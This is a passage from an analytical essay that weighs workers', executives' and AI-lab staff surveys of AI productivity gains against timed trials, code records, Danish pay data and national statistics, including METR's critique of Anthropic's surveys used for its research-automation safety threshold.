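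In an older case, the extra work fell on the most experienced people. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, comparing programming languages that the tool supported with others. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more proposed changes, while the most active quarter reviewed 6.5% more of them and made 19% fewer additions of their own. That version of Copilot is long obsolete, and the data don't show who used it, but the case is still relevant because a survey of the less active contributors alone would have found only gains.

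Extra work can also delay tasks that have nothing to do with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the mathematics of waiting lines to show how a team can spend less time on the average task and still leave people waiting longer. For randomly arriving tasks and a team that handles one at a time:

average wait = λ × (average of T²) ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × average of T))

Here *T* is the working time per task in minutes and λ is the number of tasks that arrive per minute. Because the formula squares *T*, rare but very long tasks matter a great deal. Suppose a task arrives every 100 minutes on average and always takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes ten minutes to check, but one task in ten contains a hidden error that takes another 400 minutes to fix:

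| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average working time per task | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average wait before work starts | 45 minutes | 169 minutes |

In a hypothetical example from Bartolucci and Vivo, who offer no new data, a worker could correctly report in nine cases out of ten that AI had saved her 50 minutes. But the team's average saving is only ten minutes, and customers wait almost four times as long for somebody to start on their request. The model also shows that AI can shorten the wait if it saves enough time on average or if its errors are quick to fix.

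Some of the best measurements come from hospitals, where software logs how long clinicians spend on patient messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who kept a substantial part of an AI draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who wrote from scratch. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34, and the total time did not differ significantly. A clinician who thought only about the writing would report a saving that the extra reading had cancelled out.

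### Benefits that hours leave out

Reports of time saved can also understate how useful AI is. Some workers use AI for things they could not have done without it, so they cannot sensibly estimate how many extra hours the work would have taken. JetBrains staff described work they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. Of 44 substantive answers, 36% concerned code or technology the person did not know, such as fixing a bug in an unfamiliar system. Another 25% concerned tasks that would otherwise have waited or gone to someone else.

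Such work isn't necessarily a Cadillac task. If nobody fixed a bug that would have taken ten days to fix by hand, that shows only that the fix was worth less than ten days, and it could still have been worth nine. However, in the same survey, 59% of answers about the kind of value the week's work had created included experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. Some of it may prove valuable later, but a survey about last week can't measure how much.

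Hours saved also don't measure the benefit of better quality. Suppose AI adds ten minutes to each task by pointing out possible mistakes, which prevents five errors in every hundred tasks. The worker would truthfully report that AI had slowed her down, but her employer still gains if an error takes more than 200 minutes to fix (10 ÷ 0.05).

AI may also make work less tiring without making it faster. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. Measured time savings in real use were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened, and reviewers often rated the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies. In one early pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved although reading and writing times did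 not change. The pilot compared the same service before and after it adopted the tool, so enthusiasm for something new could explain part of the improvement. A lasting improvement could matter more to a hospital than saving a few seconds per message, because burnt-out clinicians are more likely to cut their hours or leave.

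## What do AI companies learn from surveying their own staff?

AI companies use their own models in research. If a model makes their researchers more productive, they can build a better one sooner, which could raise productivity again. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) want companies to track how far this has gone, because faster progress could bring dangerous capabilities before safety research and public institutions are ready. Standard tests of AI models mostly cover programming, and a model that passes them may still be awkward to use in a real company. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 other measures and tests, including regular surveys of researchers about how they use AI and how much it helps.

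Anthropic already uses such surveys to inform its safety decisions. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. In the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it wants to notice a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development before progress becomes extremely fast.

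Outsiders could not easily judge this themselves, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls surveys of a company's employees and managers one of the best ways to learn how much such models speed up its work.

### From 16 people to 130

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about productivity several times. In a 2025 survey, it found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% productivity gain. METR reports that this survey had 132 respondents, while those in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the Opus 4.6 results, in which 16 respondents reported gains from 30% to 700%, with a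 mean of 152%.

The largest reported gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.5 times (mean) |
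| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | About 4 times (median) |

The models improved a lot over this period, so the gains probably grew. But the table can't show by how much, because the respondents changed and the questions may have too. The mean for Opus 4.6 is also sensitive to single answers. At least one of the 16 respondents reported a gain of 700%, and leaving out that answer would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%.

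The 2026 poll was worded better than many surveys. It asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless of AI, so respondents should have left out projects they took on only because AI made them easy. They could still have counted unnecessary extras within a project, such as a chart nobody needed. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it doesn't give a corrected figure.

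Greenblatt guesses that the gain is about 1.55 times, though he has little confidence in the exact number. He thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### Sixteen answers and a safety decision

Anthropic has also asked staff whether AI could replace a colleague. For its February 2026 risk report, the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model already did too well on most of the relevant tests to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They estimated how likely the model was to be able to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

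Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds that the survey does little to support it.

One problem with the survey is that its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 1%, although a 45% chance would not be reassuring. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

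Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help rule the higher risk level in or out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this may have nudged people towards saying the model was less capable. A poll on productivity could have the opposite bias, since a high number makes the company's product look good.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but Anthropic followed up only on the higher answers, so it would have missed any of the other 11 who had misread the question in the opposite way. METR (2026) also objected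 in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question and did not follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model every day to decide that the model fell short. That judgement draws on much more than a questionnaire, but Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can't check it.

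### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's productivity poll can be checked against its code records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

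Chan and colleagues cite Google's parent company, Alphabet, as saying that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. This share is harder to interpret than Anthropic's eightfold growth. Google's programmers might write as much code by hand as before, in which case total output has doubled, or they might write half as much, in which case it hasn't grown.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output:

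gain in output = (growth in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The engineer's value gain in the previous section followed the same formula.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on it:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Gain in output |
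|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.7 times |
| A third | 2 times |
| Half | 2.8 times |
| Two-thirds | 4 times |

How well code can replace other research work matters much less. If code is of little use without more planning and analysis, researchers would spend less of their time coding, only 17% of their day in one of Kwa's cases. To merge eight times as much code, they would then have to produce 23 times as much per hour, and their total output would rise 2.75 times. If code replaces other work easily, they would spend 83% of their time coding and would have to produce only 4.8 times as much code per hour, and their total output would rise 2.9 times.

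The two answers are so close partly by luck. The effects of faster coding and of moving time between tasks nearly cancel when code grows about 7.4-fold, and the actual growth is eightfold.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settles on about 2.5. This figure counts only the gain from AI agents that write code, so including AI's help with other work would raise it.

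### Three reasons to doubt the eightfold figure

AI may write longer code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' finished changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is the middle of that range, its useful code has grown only 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate falls to around two. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and it then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times. The newer models don't seem much wordier, though researchers who no longer have time to read the code may not notice if it is bloated.

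Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. Such code may still have some value. If a researcher chooses to spend an hour with AI on something that would take 25 hours by hand, the result should be worth at least one hour of her ordinary work, or 4% of those 25 hours.

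The third objection is that this reasoning fails if she does it for fun. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way best advances their research, but many people enjoy coding with AI. Suppose researchers who used to spend half their day on code now spend three-quarters of it because they like coding. They have half as much time left for everything else, so even with eight times as much code, their research output only doubles (√(8 × 0.5) = 2).

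Kwa thinks the gain would fall below twofold only if at least one of these effects were very large. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold gain plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. By Kwa's basic formula, output would then be only 1.6 times as high, close to Greenblatt's guess.

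In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic ran the poll, code per person was 5.8 times the old level. By Kwa's formula, that is a 2.4-fold gain, well below the fourfold gain that staff reported. The fourfold figure could still be right if AI had also multiplied the researchers' other output by about 2.8 (4² ÷ 5.8). That seems unlikely, because Anthropic, as quoted by Kwa, said the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". The staff's answers were therefore probably too high, though the code figure covers everyone who contributes code and the poll covered only research teams.

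### Four times the output, less than twice the pace

In April 2026, Anthropic reported the fourfold gain and also estimated that AI had less than doubled its overall pace of progress. These are different quantities. For example, a team might have 20 ideas a month and enough computing power to test ten. If AI helps it produce 80 ideas, the team can choose better ones to test, but it can still test only ten a month.

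Greenblatt estimates the effect in two steps. He first assumes that the speed of AI research depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.55 and on computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. He then attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which the researchers' extra output doesn't speed up:

speed of research = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

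speed of AI progress = ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

Kwa uses only the first step, while Anthropic thinks the effect is much weaker than either of them does:

| Estimate | Gain in researchers' output needed to double the pace | Pace if output really rose fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 times | 1.75 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | Less than 2 times |

Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, and Greenblatt is very sceptical of it. If the pace of progress depended on a fixed power of researchers' output, as in his first step, and doubling that pace took 40 times the output, a fourfold gain in output would speed up progress by only about 30%.

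The two statements are easily consistent under Anthropic's estimate, but not under Kwa's. Under Kwa's, a true fourfold gain would already have more than doubled the speed of research, so either the staff overestimated their gain or Anthropic underestimated the acceleration. Kwa's own figure of a 2.5-fold gain avoids the conflict because it implies research about 1.7 times as fast.

Progress can also be very rapid without meeting the threshold, because Anthropic counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers' output rose to 3.5 times its old level, research would be about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would have only just doubled its speed.

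In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, several Anthropic employees said that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only on the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

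By August 2026, AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before that it remained below that threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion without citing a staff survey in its discussion of research automation. Anthropic relied on daily use, the trend in its models' test scores, and a test in which models diagnose problems its engineers had once solved. It also used internal measures of acceleration, many of them secret, so staff surveys may still play a part.

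### Who should answer, and what should they estimate?

METR recommends that AI companies ask about the value of people's work instead of its speed, although its own respondents answered such questions inconsistently. Companies also need to define what they are asking about. Greenblatt lists several things that "four times more productive" could mean:

| Quantity | What the respondent estimates |
|---|---|
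| Faster staff | How many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are now |
| More staff | How many times more people the company would need without AI |
| Current work | How many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| AI's share | How much of the work AI does |

A company's AI productivity gain can differ widely depending on whether it is measured as the equivalent of faster staff or of more staff. Having four times as many staff is worth less than having staff who work four times as fast, because four people can't always divide up a job that one person could do at four times the speed. Defining the measure precisely helps readers interpret the survey answers, but it doesn't help respondents know how large the gain is.

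METR also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity, because they may be more objective about the gains than the workers. Managers see what a whole team delivers, but a manager who has pushed for AI may want to believe it works. In METR's first trial, outside experts overestimated the time saving more than the developers did. However, those experts were predicting the results of strangers, while managers would be judging people they know.

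A larger sample would also help. If individual answers typically differ from the average by a factor of two, a survey of 16 people that finds a fourfold gain has a margin of error from about 2.8 to 5.6. With 130 people, the range narrows to between 3.6 and 4.5. But adding respondents doesn't correct a bias they share. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the definitions and have thought about them in detail, even if they don't represent the whole staff. I think that is the better priority for estimating the size of the gain, provided the company reports how it chose those employees.

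Surveying the same people again would make it easier to track changes. Researchers could also compare forecasts, such as the value gain that METR's respondents predicted for March 2027, with what the respondents report at that time. A match would show that the answers were consistent, but both could still be too high.

Surveys may be more useful for comparing teams. Chan and colleagues suggest asking whether AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps researchers who make models more capable. Exaggeration would matter less if both groups did it equally, but the comparison would mislead if one group exaggerated more, for example because it was keener on AI.

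METR suggests turning its hypothetical question about giving up pay to keep AI into a real offer, so that some respondents actually lose access for a month. A company that chose those people at random could also compare their output with that of their colleagues, giving it a small trial as well as a survey.

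## Do reported gains show up in output, pay and national statistics?

If AI saves workers several percent of their hours, employer and government records should show extra output, higher pay or shorter hours, unless workers spend the saved time on something those records don't measure.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

The closest comparison between workers' reports and official records comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics agency, sent the invitations to the digital mailbox that every Dane has. In late 2024, about 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited gave complete answers. The economists linked these answers to monthly government records of each person's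 earnings, hours and occupation.

Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and offered training, 93% of workers had used one for their job, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

At first sight, AI also seems to have raised users' pay. Those whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users in the same occupation, and other users earned about 4% more. However, both groups had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how pay had changed since November 2022:

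effect of chatbots = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

Suppose users' monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 43,200 kroner, while non-users' pay rose from 37,000 to 39,960. Users still earn more, but both groups' pay grew by 8%, so the estimated effect is zero.

The actual estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were also close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They found no effect among daily users or among people who reported saving more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a clear effect either, although the estimates for single occupations are less precise.

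This method assumes that without chatbots, pay would have followed the same path in both groups. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the economists adjusted for that trend. The method also can't detect an effect that raised users' and non-users' pay equally. Such an effect seems unlikely, since 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. A bigger limitation today is that the records end in December 2024, before AI agents became common.

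By December 2024, however, chatbot users had increased the hours they worked in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job, compared with non-users. Everyone in the sample already worked in one of the 11 occupations by mid-2024, so the increase means that about four more in every hundred users than non-users had recently moved into their occupation. The pattern was strongest among IT support staff and absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training.

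Chatbots may have helped some users switch occupations, or people who are new to a job may find chatbots more useful. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but AI may not have caused this, because people often change occupation for better pay. These users were too few to raise the average for all users.

### Saving time without earning more

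Unchanged pay doesn't prove that workers saved no time. Danish users reported an average saving of about 3% of their hours. Suppose that is correct, that they spend half of the saved time on extra work, and that employers pass on a third of the extra value as pay:

effect on pay = 3% × ½ × ⅓ = 0.5%

The Danish study can rule out an average pay increase of 2%, but not one of 0.5%, so the average user did not receive the full value of a 3% productivity gain. Reports of saving an hour a day are harder to reconcile with this result, because an hour is about 13% of a 7.5-hour day. If those reports are accurate, most of the gain did not reach the workers' pay.

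AI could make workers more productive without raising their pay. Collective agreements largely set teachers' pay, regardless of what an individual teacher achieves. Other workers negotiate about once a year, and an employer who doesn't know that someone uses a chatbot has no reason to reward it. Workers may also accept the same pay for easier work. But rigid pay rules can't be the whole explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on pay among software developers and marketers, who negotiate individually.

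Workers' own answers fit the pay records well. Chatbot users reported saving time, but 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Recorded hours are an equally weak test, because they include the time that workers spend resting on the job.

A firm could also benefit by employing fewer people. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total staff hours by more than 2% compared with other workplaces. Early-career workers' share of jobs in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and firms' adoption of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of that.

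### Twice as many code changes

Pay reflects a worker's output only indirectly. Programmers' output is easier to track because software companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that told them to double their output with AI. Ten months after that order, the number of code changes merged per engineer each month, which was the company's own measure of output, had doubled.

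AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers counted the changes each developer submitted, which rose by 109%. They also compared developers' output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it kept rising with heavier use, to about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase came at about the same time for all developers, in early 2026. Better AI models could have caused it, but so could pressure to meet the target. AI therefore raised output by somewhere between 50% and 109%.

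Even the lower end is uncertain, because two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, and chance could explain both results. The researchers think the gain grows with use and that these methods understate it.

Staff don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as can happen when a company makes a count a target, because the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in the count.

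The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is reassuring but limited evidence about quality, because people undo only the errors they notice, and they were looking less closely. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The study also can't show how useful the additional code was.

Labour productivity also doesn't account for the cost of the AI tools behind the gain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

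### From code to released software

A code change has little value until somebody can use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through each stage of production. They matched every developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active in the same week a year earlier. They estimated the effects of three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

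| Measure of output | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The totals combine separate estimates from partly different groups of developers, and the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone. People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To test for this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, while those who adopted AI agents that work alongside the programmer made 109% more. The bias could therefore explain part of the gain from AI, but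 probably not most of it.

The gains shrink because people still have to review, test and release the software. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 40 for coding and 60 for everything else. The first two generations of tools together multiplied commits by about 2.4. If that means coding is 2.4 times as fast, the 40 hours become 17, and a release takes 77 hours. The team can then make 30% more releases, which is what the study found. Even if coding took no time, the team could make at most 67% more releases (100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67).

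Enthusiastic reports from programmers can therefore be accurate even if the output of finished software doesn't rise by a similar amount. According to MIT Sloan, developers tell Demirer that AI does "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". That may be true of a day's coding even if the 60 hours of other work take as long as before.

More software has reached the public, but people don't seem to use more of it. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet in both Apple's and Google's stores, each month's new apps together attracted no more users in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may struggle to get noticed,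 but the data can't show which.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) find a smaller effect on coding itself. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The estimates may differ partly because many programmers in their sample used AI lightly, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who had adopted a particular tool.

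### Ten hours saved, 10% more commits

JetBrains is one of the few companies with both spending records and staff reports. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* follows 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. It measures their AI use in tokens, the small units of text that AI providers charge for. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy-use weeks used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light-use weeks.

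In the company's survey, technical staff reported a median saving of ten hours a week, which would mean doing 50 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week. The 10% difference in commits doesn't disprove these reports, because it compares weeks of heavier and lighter AI use, not work with and without AI. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can check whether the engineers who reported the largest savings made more commits.

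Much of the reported saving came from work that does not produce commits. Staff who used an agent only for coding reported a median saving of three hours, compared with ten for those who also used it for at least two other kinds of work, such as research, planning or data analysis. The study estimates that up to two-fifths of token use does not vary with the number of commits. That token use could reflect useful analysis or wasted effort.

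### Where does the saved time go?

Workers who save time but don't produce more may be resting. Suh and Oh argue for this explanation. Their survey of a Korean online panel in May and June 2025 found almost no link between time saved and extra output. For each of their main tasks, respondents reported how AI had changed the weekly hours it took. They also reported how long they were at work and how much of that time they spent working, excluding breaks and idle time.

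The average user reported a 3.8% cut in working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The share of work time spent resting rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour. If both figures are right, rest accounts for roughly a third of the saved time, which is less than Suh and Oh's conclusion suggests. The other hour may have gone into other tasks, or workers may never have saved it.

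In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of Danish workers, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent it on more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Survey design may explain some of the contrast with the Korean results. Danish workers had to say outright, in a survey from a government agency, that they rested on the job, while rest in the Korean survey was calculated from answers about hours.

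Rest is still a benefit to workers, but official productivity figures don't measure it. Korean AI users who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, even when their output was the same.

### What executives report

Executives see a firm's sales and headcount, but they can't easily see how long a task takes. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is probably the best source on executives' views. Central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the survey's four countries, checked their identities in at least some of those countries, and did not pay them for taking part. These precautions should keep out people who only pretend to run a company.

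Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, and American executives expected 2.25%. The executives also expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, while American employees who answered the same questions expected it to rise by 0.5%.

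The executives' answers do not necessarily contradict the workers'. If workers save about 2% of all hours and spend half of that time on additional work, output per worker rises by about 1%. A firm whose sales go up or down by 5% in an ordinary year could not notice this, so many executives who report "no impact" may mean only that they saw none.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US finance executives with the support of two regional Federal Reserve banks. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But when the economists calculated the gain from revenue and headcount instead, it was only about 0.6%.

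The lower figure also comes from executives' estimates, in this case of how much AI had changed their revenue and headcount, although Fortune describes it as coming from actual revenue and employment data. The comparison therefore shows that the executives' answers were inconsistent, but not which answer was right.

The averages are also rough because executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which Baslandze and colleagues counted as 3%. If 60% of firms chose that range for output per worker and the rest reported no change, the calculated average would be 1.8%, even if each gain was really 1%.

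Baslandze and colleagues think revenue will catch up later. John Graham, one of the economists, also told Fortune that finance chiefs may just be optimistic about AI's potential. Executives' public statements support both explanations. According to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, AI's share of executives' comments about productivity on these investor calls rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025, but the executives often talked about future benefits.

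### A small gain in noisy national figures

Reports from American workers in late 2024 implied that AI could raise national output by about 1.1%. Official productivity figures are too noisy to confirm this.

Productivity growth depends on how fast the saving increases, not on how large it is. If AI saves 2% of hours this year and 2% next year, it adds nothing to growth next year. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), the reported saving rose from 1.4% of all hours in late 2024 to 2.17% a year and a half later. Suppose that every report was accurate and workers spent all the saved time on production. With labour's share of production costs at 0.57, the effect on growth would be:

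0.57 × (2.17% − 1.4%) ÷ 1.5 years ≈ 0.3 percentage points a year

Now suppose that productivity normally grows by 1.5% a year, but that growth in a single year is typically one percentage point higher or lower, for reasons such as recessions. Averaging over several years reduces this variation, but only slowly:

typical error of the average = 1 percentage point ÷ √(number of years)

Averaged over four years, the typical error is 0.5 points a year, which is larger than the 0.3 points a year from AI. AI's effect would have to continue at the same rate for about 44 years to be twice the typical error. An effect of one point a year would reach that level after four years.

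Statistical agencies also revise their early estimates as better data arrive. If they revised hours worked down by 0.5%, measured productivity would rise by 0.5%, even though nobody had worked any differently. That is almost half of the 1.1%.

National figures are more useful for testing extreme claims. If the 39% of workers who use AI in a typical week had become twice as productive in all their work, the same method would imply a rise in national output of about 22% (0.57 × 39%), which is too large for an ordinary recession or data revision to hide. The figures can therefore rule out the most literal reading of some workers' reports, but they can't distinguish a 1% gain from no gain.

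### Do industries that save more time grow faster?

Comparing industries avoids some of this noise, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects many of them at once. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the RPS, compared the time savings workers report in each industry with that industry's productivity growth. Productivity has tended to grow faster, relative to its earlier trend, where workers report larger savings. Random answers would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which suggests that the reports are at least partly right.

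Faster growth in industries with larger reported savings doesn't show that AI caused the growth. Information and finance firms, whose workers report some of the largest savings, differ from hotels in many other ways. They may have invested more in other software, or cut staff after overhiring. Growing firms may also have more money to spend on AI, so growth could lead to AI use rather than the reverse.

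If workers in one industry save one percentage point more of their hours than those in another, the extra savings alone should add no more than about one point to its output per hour. If its productivity grew two or three points more than the other's, something else must explain most of the difference, or workers must be understating what AI does for them. With few industries, one or two unusual ones can also change the measured relationship between time savings and productivity growth.

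### Why the gains might shrink

Overstated reports and unproductive use of the saved time can look exactly the same in output data. The average American user reports saving about 5.5% of their hours. Three simple cases show the problem:

| | True saving | Share spent on extra work | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports, no extra rest | 5.5% | All | 5.5% |
| Accurate reports, half the saved time spent resting | 5.5% | Half | 2.75% |
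| Reports twice the true saving, no extra rest | 2.75% | All | 2.75% |

An employer who sees 2.75% more work can't tell the second case from the third. Timed trials are better evidence that workers overstate their gains. METR's first trial found a large overstatement, but it used tools that programmers have since replaced. The evidence that workers are resting comes almost entirely from their own answers.

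The evidence for the bottleneck explanation is stronger, at least in software, because Demirer and colleagues used the same method to measure each stage from writing code to releasing it. How much bottlenecks matter in other fields depends on the job. A translator who works alone may have few later stages to wait for, while a lawyer who finishes a draft sooner may still wait a week for the client to read it.

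If employers passed on little of the gain in pay, that could explain why Danish users earn no more than before. But the gain should still have raised sales per employee, and executives see no change there.

Better quality could be a real gain that doesn't show up in the records. If AI improves a report but the client pays the same fee, the firm's revenue doesn't change. Danish users reported better quality, especially where employers encouraged chatbots, but these are self-reports too. In software, a growing share of new apps have hardly any users, which is a reason to doubt that quality has improved.

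Finally, the gains may come later. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms often have to spend paid hours retraining staff and reorganising work before a new technology produces anything. Something similar is happening with AI. Of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers said chatbots had created, about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, and 35% involved checking its output or making sure that people used it properly.

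Delay is a plausible explanation, but without a deadline it could explain almost any disappointing result. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect a gain of 1.4% by about the end of 2028. If 89% of them still report no effect then, delay will be a much less plausible explanation.
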